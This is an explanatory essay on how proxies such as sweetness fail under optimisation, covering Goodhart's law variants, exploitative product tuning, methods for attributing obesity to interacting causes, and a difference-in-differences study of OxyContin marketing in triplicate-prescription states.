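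Microbes might do this in several ways. Some make substances identical to human neurotransmitters, including dopamine, and others make peptides that closely resemble the hormones that regulate hunger. Mice raised without microbes have more sweetness receptors in their guts than normal mice and prefer sweeter food. One gut bacterium causes cells in the gut wall to secrete more of the carbohydrates it eats. In people, the evidence is circumstantial. For example, people who craved chocolate had different microbial products in their urine from people who were indifferent to it, even when both groups ate the same diet.

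These findings show that microbes can affect their host. Microbes also vary enormously, and one could certainly gain at its host's expense. But none of this evidence shows that particular microbes became common because of the cravings they cause. There is also reason to doubt it, because a microbe that spends energy making a chemical that causes cravings attracts food for its neighbors too, including competitors that don't make the chemical. Alcock and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They expect manipulation mainly where a few species dominate the gut, and therefore predict that people with less diverse microbes will eat worse.

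They also propose two tests. If the hypothesis is right, an animal given microbes that specialize in seaweed should come to prefer seaweed, and an animal raised on a monotonous diet should come to prefer that diet because its microbes have adapted to it. The rival idea, that cravings result from missing nutrients, predicts that the animal on the monotonous diet will want something new.

Their case against mismatch is weaker. They point out that people crave chocolate, which ancient humans never ate and which meets no nutritional need. But a supernormal stimulus is new by definition, and chocolate is full of sugar and fat. For now, gut microbes are a possible exploiter, but they could contribute nothing.

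### Goodhart's law

AI researchers have a related way of classifying how proxies fail, based on Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. In all of them, a regulator (whoever makes the choices) cares about a goal G but has to choose by a proxy M.

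In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Options with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error, so their G is usually lower than their M. If a food's sweetness is its nutritional value plus noise, and the value and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, then a food with a sweetness of 2 has an expected nutritional value of only 1. But sweeter food is still more nutritious on average, so regressional Goodhart alone can't make the pursuit of sweetness harmful.

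In extremal Goodhart, choosing by the proxy leads to conditions in which the proxy's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were built to measure. Similarly, the rule "sweeter is better" worked for choosing fruit but fails when it leads people to drink liters of cola. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

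In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If a teacher raises a pupil's test score by changing the number on the page, the pupil learns nothing. Calorie-free sweeteners and contraception work rather like this, since they let people have the proxy (sweetness or sex) without the calories or pregnancies that used to come with it, and the pleasure needn't be extreme.

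In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the failure. The standard example, which is probably a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

These forms are a useful but incomplete match for the causes of human failures. The extremal form corresponds to unaimed novelty, the causal form to self-directed search and the adversarial form to exploiters. But humans don't choose food in order to maximize fitness, so G has to stand for what selection favored and not for anyone's intention. A more serious problem is that the four forms overlap. An adversary does its damage by pushing a proxy to extremes, making the proxy's errors worse or changing what causes it. In a discussion of *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critic objected that the adversarial form is defined by agents while the others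 are defined by statistics. Manheim replied that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or a lack of coordination. His *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that agents can stumble into such failures or exploit them intentionally.

A proxy failure can be both extremal and adversarial, because "extremal" describes how the proxy fails and "adversarial" describes who made it fail. Proving that sweetness misleads people at extreme levels doesn't show that the cola company is blameless, since someone may have searched for those levels.

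The amount of searching also affects how bad the failure gets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between proxy and goal, particularly how often that gap is extremely large. If huge gaps are fairly common, the options that score highest on the proxy may be those with the largest gaps. For food, this suggests that someone who eats whatever is nearby will seldom encounter the worst products, while a company that tries thousands of recipes is more likely to find them.

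### Six products

| Product | Does someone vary it? | Do they keep what draws a response? | Do they gain regardless? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined sugar | Slightly | Hardly | Yes | Self-directed search, then an unaimed fall in price |
| Food dried for shelf life | Yes | No | Yes | Unaimed novelty |
| Snack tuned by taste panels | Yes | Yes | Yes, if harm is slow | Deliberate design |
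| Contraceptive pill | Yes | Not the response of the sex drive | Depends on the standard | Self-directed search |
| Broadcast television | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes, if advertisers pay | Exploiter for programs, novelty for the set |
| Ranked feed | Yes | Yes, continuously | Yes, if advertisers pay | Exploiter |

Refined sugar shows why it is best to judge each property of a product separately. People deliberately extracted sugar for its sweetness. But one bag of white sugar is much like another, so producers have competed mainly on cost, and they could make sugar cheap without studying appetites. A soft-drink company that tests how much sugar to add is a separate case.

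Drying food removes water, which leaves more calories in each gram. Someone who dries fruit or meat to keep it through the winter chooses the method that best prevents spoilage. The extra calories per gram are a side effect, like the alkenes in the early orchids, so any effect they have on how much people eat counts as unaimed.

The snack is the clearest example of an exploiter among the foods. A panel scores several recipes, and the company sells the one with the best scores. The company's gain depends on whether people buy the snack again, so a snack that made them sick within the hour would fail. If the harm takes ten years and comes from the whole diet, it will hardly affect sales. The answer to the third question is therefore yes, because the harm is slow.

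People who wanted the pill drove its development. In the 1950s, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger encouraged the biologist Gregory Pincus to develop it, and the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for much of the work. The researchers varied compounds and doses, and kept those that prevented ovulation with tolerable side effects. Manufacturers profit although their customers have fewer descendants, so the answer to the third question is yes by the standard of fitness. By the standard of considered preferences it is mostly no, since a pill that failed to do what women wanted would lose its market. Either way, nobody selected the pill for how strongly it excited a drive such as the desire for sex, so it isn't an exploiter's product in the way the snack is.

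The television set made moving pictures available at home at any hour, but its inventors did not keep adjusting it to hold people's attention. Commercial networks did keep adjusting the programs. They tried out shows, measured their audiences, canceled the unpopular ones and sold the viewers' time to advertisers. But they usually had to wait weeks or months to learn which changes worked, and everyone watching a channel saw the same thing. A public broadcaster with a fixed budget gains less from each extra hour of viewing, so the third answer is less certain for it.

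A ranked feed is a list of posts or videos that software orders for each user. The software can learn from every pause and swipe and change what it offers within minutes. People who post add a second round of selection by imitating whatever got views. Engineers design the software but not the resulting feed in detail, and the software selects content they might never have thought of. The feed therefore combines deliberate design with unplanned selection.

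The company also relies on a proxy of its own, such as clicks or minutes watched, which may be a poor guide even to its long-term profit. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse. A feed ranked by surveys about which posts people were glad to have seen would still try different posts and keep some of them, but it would select for a response much closer to the user's considered preferences. A feed that shows friends' posts in order of time doesn't select for the strongest response, although the friends may do so when they choose what to post.

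### Cases without a clear answer

The three questions work least well when the answer depends on scale. In the town of fifty bakeries, the answer to the second question is no for each baker and yes for the trade. Both answers are correct. The baker is the right unit for deciding whether a particular baker behaved badly, but the trade is the right unit for explaining why buns got sweeter, because replacing one baker would have changed nothing.

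The evidence needed to tell the two apart is often missing, because companies rarely publish the recipes they rejected or the feeds they tried and dropped. A popular product might be the winner of a hundred tests or a lucky first attempt, and its profit doesn't show which, because both make money. Documents from lawsuits, patents and former employees can help, but they come mostly from large firms that somebody had a reason to investigate, so a lack of documents about a small snack maker is weak evidence that it never tested anything.

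The answers can also be partly yes. A restaurant owner who drops unpopular dishes a few times a year is selecting by customer response, as a feed does constantly. If both count as exploiters, the label covers nearly all of commerce and is of little use. It is more informative to estimate how many variants the process tries, how quickly and accurately it measures the response, and how much of the harm comes back to the party that gains. The restaurant tries few variants and measures the response slowly and roughly, and much of the harm comes back to the owner because regulars complain in person. A large video platform tries far more variants and measures the response within minutes, but its operators may never hear that someone slept badly.

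Finally, an exploiter and an unaimed change may produce the same property together. Farming and processing made fat cheap, a company found out how much of it customers like in a biscuit, and the biscuit now has more calories per gram than bread. Fat would still be cheap without the company, but few people could afford the biscuit if fat were expensive. Asking the three questions correctly identifies the company as an exploiter, but it doesn't show how many of the extra calories are due to the company and how many to the price of fat. That requires a comparison with a world in which the biscuit, the fat or both are different.

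## Choosing the comparison and dividing the effect between causes

A company that tunes its biscuits to sell probably makes some customers fatter than they would otherwise be. How much fatter depends on what they would eat without the company, which might be plainer biscuits at the same price, another company's tuned biscuits, or very little of anything because food was scarce. The question of how much obesity is due to exploitation therefore has no answer until someone specifies the counterfactual, which is the real or estimated situation they compare with the actual one to measure a cause's effect.

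### Four possible comparisons

One possible comparison is with a world where food is as cheap and plentiful as it is now but there are no exploiters, so nobody chooses recipes, packages or slogans by how well they sell. This comparison measures what exploiters add to the effect of abundance, so it suits a government considering rules for food companies. People would still cook for themselves, and if home-made puddings were nearly as hard to resist as factory ones, removing the exploiters would change little. The comparison has to remove all the exploiters, because by Akerlof and Shiller's argument another seller would eventually replace any single one that closed.

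In the opposite comparison, the exploiters remain but the abundance is gone. For example, a country could ration sugar and fat but let confectioners compete for customers' coupons. The confectioners would have a strong incentive to make their sweets more tempting, but few people could buy enough of them to become obese.

To explain a recent trend, someone might compare an industry today with the same industry when it was less able to exploit people, such as food companies before they could aim advertisements at individual shoppers. This measures only the effect of the increase in exploitation. That effect could be small even if exploitation as a whole does great harm, because the companies may already have been doing most of that harm before the increase.

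Writers on mismatch usually compare the present with the ancestral environment, which lacked both abundance and exploiters, as well as cars, desk jobs, antibiotics and much else. This comparison can show that modern conditions cause obesity, but not which ones do.

Researchers who estimate the health effects of a risk face a similar choice. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists four standard levels of exposure to compare with the current one: the safest level, even if nobody can reach it; a level that is imaginable but may be unlikely soon; a level that some population already has; and a level chosen with the cost of reaching it in mind. For diarrhea, the study used an imaginable level, at which everyone boils and filters their drinking water, among other precautions. For the tuning of food, the safest level might be a world in which no seller had ever tested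 a recipe, while some population may already have strict rules on food advertising. Exploitation would account for less of today's obesity in a comparison with that population than in a comparison with the world without tests.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher could observe four versions of the same town, with the same people in each, and count how many adults are obese:

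| | Without exploitation | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Without abundance | 10% | 12% |
| With abundance | 18% | 30% |

The actual town has both causes, so 30% of its adults are obese. With neither cause, 10% would be, so abundance and exploitation together add 20 percentage points.

A cause's attributable share is the fraction of an outcome that would disappear if that cause were removed and the others left in place. Removing exploitation would lower the obesity rate from 30% to 18%. That is 12 of the 20 added points, so exploitation's attributable share of the added obesity is 60%. Removing abundance would lower the rate from 30% to 12%, or by 18 of the 20 points, so its share is 90%. The two shares add up to 150%.

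Abundance alone adds 8 points and exploitation alone adds 2, but together they add 20. The remaining 10 points are the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both causes are present. Removing either cause removes the whole interaction, so both shares include it and they add up to more than the total effect.

The shares also depend on the number we divide by. If we divide by all 30 obese adults in every 100 in the town, including the 10 who would be obese anyway, exploitation accounts for 12 (40%) and abundance for 18 (60%). These shares still count the interaction twice. They add up to 100% only because the interaction happens to be as large as the group that would be obese anyway.

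Researchers can't observe four versions of a real town, so they have to estimate the missing rates from experiments or from places where one cause changed without the other.

### The order problem and the Shapley division

Introducing the causes one at a time gives shares that always add up to the total effect. If abundance comes first, it raises the rate from 10% to 18%, and exploitation then raises it to 30%, so abundance accounts for 8 points and exploitation for 12. If exploitation comes first, it accounts for only 2 points and abundance for 18. The total is 20 points either way, but the share due to abundance more than doubles when it comes last.

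*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes that such sequential figures can be useful when health measures take effect one after another. Suppose the town's government first bans the tuning of food and later makes food scarce. Obesity falls by 12 points and then by 8. If the order is reversed, it falls by 18 and then by 2, so whichever measure comes first looks more effective.

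Where the causes have no real order, a common solution is to average over all possible orders. The result is called the Shapley value, and it comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how people can divide what they gain by working together. Abundance gets (8 + 18) / 2 = 13 points, and exploitation gets (2 + 12) / 2 = 7. Giving each cause its effect alone plus half of the interaction produces the same figures, 8 + 5 = 13 and 2 + 5 = 7. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) showed that climate scientists had been using both methods without knowing that they give the same result for any number of causes.

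For *n* causes, the points that go to cause *i* are

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of the other causes, including the empty set. |S| is the number of causes in S, and v(S) is the number of points those causes together add. The second bracket is what cause *i* adds when the causes in S are already there, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those causes come before it. With two causes, that fraction is always one half. Each extra cause doubles the number of combinations to test. Adding self-directed search to the example would require eight versions of the town, and Jansma needed 16,384 runs of a simple climate model to divide global warming exactly among 14 influences.

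The 7 points assigned to exploitation are the average of two effects. Obesity would fall by 12 points if exploitation stopped, and exploitation would have added 2 points if it had been the only cause. This average does not predict the effect of any change.

The division is a convention because it depends on a rule for sharing the interaction, and no observation of this town or others could show that the rule is right. The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the parts add up to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, causes that always make the same difference get the same amount, and the division of a sum of outcomes is the sum of their separate divisions. The equal-treatment condition may be fair, but someone could reasonably hold that companies should bear the whole interaction because they chose to tune food that was already cheap. That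 judgment about responsibility would give exploitation 12 points instead of 7.

Real data also allow more than one division. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.12% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For a patient with both exposures, the division of responsibility depends on the rule applied to these four risks. Splitting joint effects equally assigns about 52% to smoking and 46% to asbestos. A rule that is harsher on employers assigns 56% to 57% to asbestos, and one that is harsher on smokers assigns 61% to 62% to smoking. Another rule assigns 37% to the patient's own vulnerability. In the invented town, the equal split assigns 13 of the 30 points to abundance, 7 to exploitation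 and the remaining 10 to neither.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin went further in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), arguing that one cannot meaningfully divide a single event among causes that interact. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot tell who built more of the wall by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. This is a good objection to treating the 13 and the 7 as discoveries. It does not affect the 12 and the 18, which are predictions of what would happen if one cause disappeared. A government choosing between policies mostly needs those predictions rather than the division.

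### Why shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists often explain such totals with a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce an outcome, and each condition is a component cause. Diagrams show each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. If any component is missing, that sufficient cause is incomplete and does not produce the outcome. The same disease can have several sufficient causes, and these can share components.

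One person in the town might become obese only if food is cheap, companies tune it, and the person has a large appetite. Removing any one of these causes would prevent the obesity, so each is responsible for 100% of the case, and the three shares add up to 300%.

The four rates limit how many such people there can be. If neither abundance nor exploitation protects anyone from obesity, then by the method of Luo and colleagues, between 10 and 12 of every 100 adults are obese only because both causes are present. Another 6 to 8 would become obese with abundance alone but not with exploitation alone, up to 2 with exploitation alone but not with abundance alone, and up to 2 with either one alone. The rates can't narrow these ranges because they show how many people are obese in each version of the town, but not whether they are the same people.

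*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives a similar example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 people per year. The rate would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking is therefore responsible for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares has "no upper limit", because one can always add more component causes.

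Forgetting this can lead people to dismiss a cause too early. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures contributed to as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, since a cancer that smoking helped to cause may also have needed a workplace exposure. Similarly, abundance accounts for 90% of the added obesity in the invented town, but exploitation still accounts for 60%, not just the remaining 10%.

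Published tables can encourage the mistake. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, discusses a famous 1981 table in which Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed 30% of US cancer deaths to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller shares to other causes. Their best estimates added up to 97%, and many readers thought the table completely divided the deaths between causes. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the listed shares came to about 100 by coincidence.

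An attributable share also leaves out some cases in which the cause played a part. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction by Sander Greenland and James Robins between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the cause, and etiologic cases, in which the cause contributed to what actually happened. For example, some people would be obese with either abundance or exploitation alone. Tuned snacks may have made them fat, but they would be obese without the tuning too, so the 12 points don't include them.

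### Level, change and differences between people

The question "How much of obesity is due to exploitation?" can be about how common obesity is, how much it has risen, or why some people are obese and others aren't. The answers can be completely different, even in the same town.

In the invented town, exploitation accounts for 40% of the level of obesity, since 12 of the 30 points would disappear without it. Its share of the rise since 1970 depends on which cause came first, even though today's town is the same either way. If food was already abundant in 1970 and exploitation arrived later, obesity rose from 18% to 30%, and exploitation accounts for the entire rise. If exploitation was already there in 1970 and abundance arrived later, obesity rose from 12% to 30%, and exploitation accounts for none of the rise on its own because it stayed the same.

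Suppose also that everyone in the town pays the same prices and sees the same products. Neither abundance nor exploitation can then explain why one person is obese and their neighbor is not. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) warned that if everyone has the same exposure to a necessary cause, comparing sick people with healthy ones will show only what makes some people more susceptible. Krieger quotes his example that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, we would conclude from such studies that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

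Chickens get yellow legs if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland describe a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds, sees yellow legs in only one, and thinks the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and thinks the trait comes from diet. Each is right about what causes the differences within their own flock, but yellow legs require both the genes and the corn.

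This is why obesity can be highly heritable even if the environment caused its entire rise. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how much of anyone's weight comes from their genes. Suppose cheap food makes every adult in a country five kilograms heavier. The differences in weight between people stay the same, and so does the heritability of weight, although the environment caused the whole increase.

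Something close to this happened in Sweden. Rokholm, Silventoinen and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Genetic Variance of Body Mass Index during the Swedish Obesity Epidemic*, used military records of almost 1.5 million young men born between 1951 and 1983. Obesity rose from 0.8% in the earliest birth year to 4.4% in the latest, far too quickly for a change in the population's genes to explain it. They estimated heritability by doubling the correlation in body mass index (weight divided by height squared) between full brothers, who share on average half of the genes that vary. This method assumes that growing up in the same home does not make brothers more alike, and separate data on twins supported that assumption. Heritability rose from 75% to 78.8%, but the change was not statistically significant.

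The differences between the Swedish men grew, unlike those in the five-kilogram example. The genetic part of the variation rose from 4.3 to 7.9, while the rest rose only from 1.4 to 2.0. The new environment seems to have affected genetically susceptible men most, which is an interaction between genes and environment. *Genetic risk for high body mass index* reports that in Britain, too, similar genetic differences had larger effects on body mass index in generations born later in the obesity epidemic.

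Heritability can also vary between homes at the same time. *Variation in the Heritability of Child Body Mass Index* (Schrempft, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 925 pairs of four-year-old twins. The heritability of body mass index was 86% in homes that did more to encourage weight gain and 39% in homes that did less. High heritability is therefore no reason to think the environment matters little. Lewontin notes that a simple change in the environment could completely change even a trait with a heritability of 100%. But none of this research separates the effects of abundance from those of exploitation, because both are part of the environment.

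### Common errors

People often treat the last cause to arrive as the whole cause. Rothman and Greenland point out that when someone flips a switch to turn on a light, the wiring, the power supply and the bulb are just as necessary as the switch. We notice the switch because it usually acts last. Online advertisers make the same mistake when they give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement a customer clicked. In the town where exploitation arrived after 1970, it accounts for the whole rise, but it would have added only 2 points if food had still been scarce.

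Another error is to treat abundance as independent of the firms that helped to produce it. The invented example does this, and Luo and colleagues likewise assume that neither of their causes affects the other. But a large food company may both tune a biscuit and make it cheap. If closing the town's food companies ended abundance as well as tuning, obesity would fall by 20 points instead of 12. Abundance also encourages tuning, because cheap ingredients and customers with money to spare make it profitable. If scarcity put the exploiters out of business, removing abundance would also lower obesity by the full 20 points.

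It helps to name an activity, such as choosing recipes by their sales, rather than a company or an industry, because one can then ask what would happen if the activity stopped while factories kept making cheap food. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead propose dividing the total effect according to the order in which the causes act. This could work well when each cause leads to the next. It is less suitable for food, where abundance encourages exploitation and the companies' profits pay for more abundance.

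The success of a remedy also doesn't identify the cause, because blocking any component cause prevents some cases. In the invented town, either a ban on tuning or a return to scarcity would reduce obesity, but neither success would prove the other cause unimportant. A special diet can prevent the intellectual disability that results from phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, but that doesn't show that genes play no part. A remedy may not even act on anything that changed. For example, a drug that suppresses appetite can make people thinner, although a lack of the drug didn't make them obese.

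A remedy's failure can also mislead us about the cause. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* distinguishes between disease that different past exposure would have prevented and disease that changing exposure now could still prevent. If the town's companies stopped tuning food tomorrow, many adults who had already gained weight would probably keep it for years. Obesity might then fall by much less than 12 points, even if those 12 points would never have appeared without the tuning.

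## Study designs that can separate the two, and how they mislead

Several study designs can help to estimate the rates that nobody can observe in a real town. They vary different things, so they can estimate different shares:

| Design | What varies | What stays the same | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial experiment | Abundance and exploitation, separately | Everything else, on average, through random assignment | Both attributable shares and the interaction |
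| Withdrawal of one tool, such as advertising or the ranking of a feed | That tool | Abundance and the seller's other tools | The tool's attributable share |
| Staggered arrival of a product or firm | The date of arrival | Lasting differences between places, and changes that all places share | What the arrival added to existing conditions |
| Economies with plenty but little marketing | Exploitation, along with much else | Abundance, if it really is similar | Roughly, the rate with abundance alone |
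| Populations moving from subsistence to markets | Abundance, exploitation and most of daily life | Ancestry and some of the culture | The combined effect |
| Animals fed by people | The amount of food | The absence of products tuned to that animal | Whether abundance is enough for that species |
| Internal company documents | Nothing | Nothing | No share, only whether the firm searched for a response |

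### Experiments and bans

A factorial experiment varies two or more causes and tests every combination. Suppose a canteen randomly assigns 400 volunteers to four groups, which get either plain or tuned food at either high or low prices. The four groups' average intakes correspond to the four versions of the invented town.

The interaction is harder to measure than either cause's average effect because it is the difference between tuning's effect when food is cheap and its effect when food is expensive. Its margin of error is twice that of tuning's average effect, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many people. A small experiment can therefore miss a large interaction. This may have happened if the confidence interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter.

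A canteen experiment also lasts weeks, while obesity takes years to develop. The experiment would overstate the tuned food's long-term effect if the volunteers tired of it after a month, and understate it if they slowly acquired a taste for it. If the gap between the groups is still growing or shrinking on the last day, the trial was too short. Feeding trials are among the best evidence on obesity, but they have this weakness too.

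Experiments on individuals miss effects that work through other people. If half the staff of an office agree to stop buying tuned biscuits, the other half will still bring theirs to meetings, so comparing the two halves will understate the biscuits' effect. According to an abstract quoted on Marginal Revolution, the economists David Cutler and Travis Donahoe found no outside change in supply or demand large enough to explain three decades of rising opioid deaths, so they tested whether some people's use increases other people's demand. If it does, a trial that assigned opioids to individual patients would miss part of the harm. Assigning whole towns or schools at random avoids much of this problem. Where that is impossible, researchers can check whether the effect is larger in places where more people took part.

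Advertising bans remove one tool of exploitation and leave the food as cheap as before. The usual problem is that something else replaces the advertising. The company may spend the money on price promotions or better shelf space, or a rival that never advertised may win its customers. The ban then appears to have had little effect, and a reader may wrongly conclude that exploitation had little effect. If sales of the advertised brand fall but total sales of similar products don't, such a replacement has probably happened. A study can also overstate a ban's effect, because governments tend to ban things that people are already turning against. In that case, sales will have started to fall before the ban.

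### Comparisons between places and populations

If a restaurant chain reaches some towns in 2010 and others in 2015, researchers can compare weight gain in the early towns with weight gain in the towns still without it. But chains open first where they expect to sell most, and people there may already be eating more each year. If so, the study overstates the chain's effect, and researchers will find in the records that weights were rising faster in the early towns even before 2010. A subtler error can arise from 2015 if researchers compare the late towns with the early ones. If the chain's effect grows over time, people in the early towns are still gaining weight because of it, so the late towns look less affected than they are.

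A new chain also brings cheap food and more places to buy it, so even a flawless study of its arrival measures abundance and exploitation together. If prices fell or the number of outlets rose sharply in the year the advertising began, the study can't attribute the whole effect to advertising.

Some planned economies came close to having plenty of food but few brands and advertisements. Studying such a country could show what abundance does without exploitation. But its people might also have queued for food, chosen among few products and done heavier work. If those conditions kept them thin, a comparison with a market economy would overstate the effect of exploitation. Researchers should first check whether people in the two countries bought similar amounts of food and spent similar amounts of time and a similar share of their wages on it.

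The Turkana of northwest Kenya are one of the changing populations that Lea and colleagues recommend studying. They were historically nomadic herders who got about 80% of their diet from milk, meat, blood and other animal products. Turkana who live in cities in central Kenya have more body fat, higher cholesterol and higher blood pressure than those in remote areas. *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* examines which parts of this change affect health and, as its title indicates, singles out the built environment. This helps separate causes that arrive together, but a measure of one cause can still pick up the effects of the others. When that happens, the estimate for one usually changes a lot when the analysis includes another.

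Animals that people feed are a good way to test the effects of abundance without a seller. If laboratory rats grow fat on unlimited plain chow, plenty of food and little exercise are enough to fatten a rat. A fat raccoon that lives on discarded pizza is weaker evidence, because a recipe that a company tuned for people may appeal to raccoons too. Counting the raccoon as a case of abundance alone would understate the role of exploitation. It would help to know whether raccoons gain as much weight on equally plentiful plain food.

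Company documents can show that a firm tried out variants and kept those that worked, but not how much difference this made. An executive who praises a campaign may be hoping for a bonus, and sales may have grown just as fast in places where the campaign never ran. Documents are more useful when they reveal where a firm decided not to market heavily, because researchers can then compare those places with the rest. Economists used this approach to study the marketing of OxyContin.

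### The launch of OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in the United States in January 1996. Each pill holds a large dose that it releases over 12 hours, but someone who crushes or dissolves the pill gets the whole dose at once. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how Purdue promoted OxyContin to primary care doctors for long-term pain not caused by cancer, a market that opioid makers had barely entered. Purdue falsely claimed that the drug was safer than other opioids and had little potential for abuse.

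Few companies fit the definition of an exploiter as well as Purdue. It tested doctors' reactions in focus groups, ranked doctors by how many opioids they prescribed, and sent its representatives mainly to the top prescribers. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the sales force grew from 318 to 671 people and the list of targeted doctors from 33,000 to 94,000. Representatives earned an average salary of $55,000 plus annual bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000. Revenue from OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000, and by then there were already reports of widespread abuse. Purdue selected for doctors' responses, and through doctors it reached patients' desire for relief or for a high.

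OxyContin launched nationwide, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed its effect with everything else that changed in the late 1990s. Purdue's own files provided a way around this. Marketplace's *A new piece of the opioid crisis origin story revealed* describes how its reporters found dozens of previously sealed documents at a West Virginia courthouse in 2017, including a secret 1995 focus group report. Alpert and colleagues obtained more files through public records requests. The documents repeatedly mention "triplicate" states, where doctors had to prescribe strong opioids on a state form with three copies. The doctor kept one, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities.

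Doctors in these states disliked the paperwork and feared government scrutiny. The focus group report concluded that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". The five states with triplicate rules at launch were California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas. All had adopted them years earlier, California in 1939, so the rules were not a reaction to OxyContin.

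Alpert and colleagues compared the five with the other states by a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect = (N_after − N_before) − (T_after − T_before)

where N is the death rate in the non-triplicate states and T is the rate in the triplicate states. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups and any change they share. It gives the right answer only if the two rates would have moved in parallel had both groups been equally exposed to the launch. From 1983 to 1995 they did move roughly in parallel, with the triplicate states somewhat higher.

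The launch reached the two groups very differently. In 2000, distributors shipped more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to the non-triplicate states. Shipments of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the rules mostly didn't cover, were nearly identical in the two groups throughout. Within a few years of the launch, the non-triplicate states had the higher overdose death rate, and the gap kept widening:

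| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people per year | Increase over the estimated rate with triplicate rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Until 2010, the gap in opioid deaths came mainly from prescription opioids. Later, heroin and then fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, accounted for more of it. From 1996 to 2017, the non-triplicate states had on average 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have had 4.21 fewer (34%) if they had been triplicate states at the launch. Deaths involving opioids would have been 45% lower.

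They also estimate that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the US overdose death rate since 1996. This is much larger than the 34% figure partly because it is a share of the rise rather than of the level. The 79% estimate is also for a hypothetical country with no OxyContin at all. Every state had some, so the estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

### Rival explanations for the gap

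Four of the triplicate states are among the largest in the country, and large states might have diverged from smaller ones anyway. But the estimated effect grew when Alpert and colleagues compared the triplicate states only with the four largest other states. It also grew when they compared them only with states that had some other kind of prescription monitoring in 1996, which might have been equally careful about opioids. Results were similar for large cities alone. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease showed no comparable break after 1996, though they should also have diverged if despair had been rising faster in the non-triplicate states.

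Alpert and colleagues also tested how often chance would produce such a gap. Many times over, they picked five non-triplicate states at random and reran the analysis as if those states had triplicate rules. No set of five had overdose growth as low as the real triplicate states in all three periods, so it is hard to dismiss the gap as an accident of which states had the forms.

The cause is less certain, because the triplicate rules limited supply as well as marketing. Earlier studies had found that such rules greatly reduced prescriptions of the drugs they covered. In 2001 only 57.6% of California's doctors requested the required forms, and the rest couldn't have prescribed OxyContin even if a sales representative had convinced them.

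To separate the two, Alpert and colleagues looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped their triplicate rules in 1994. In 1995 doctors there still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states. After the launch, however, overdose deaths in the two states rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the rules. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main driver. The test shows that cautious habits left over from old rules didn't protect a state. But it can't rule out an effect of rules still in force while doctors were deciding whether to adopt the drug. The two causes changed together in Indiana and Michigan too, because dropping the rules removed both the paperwork and Purdue's reason to stay away.

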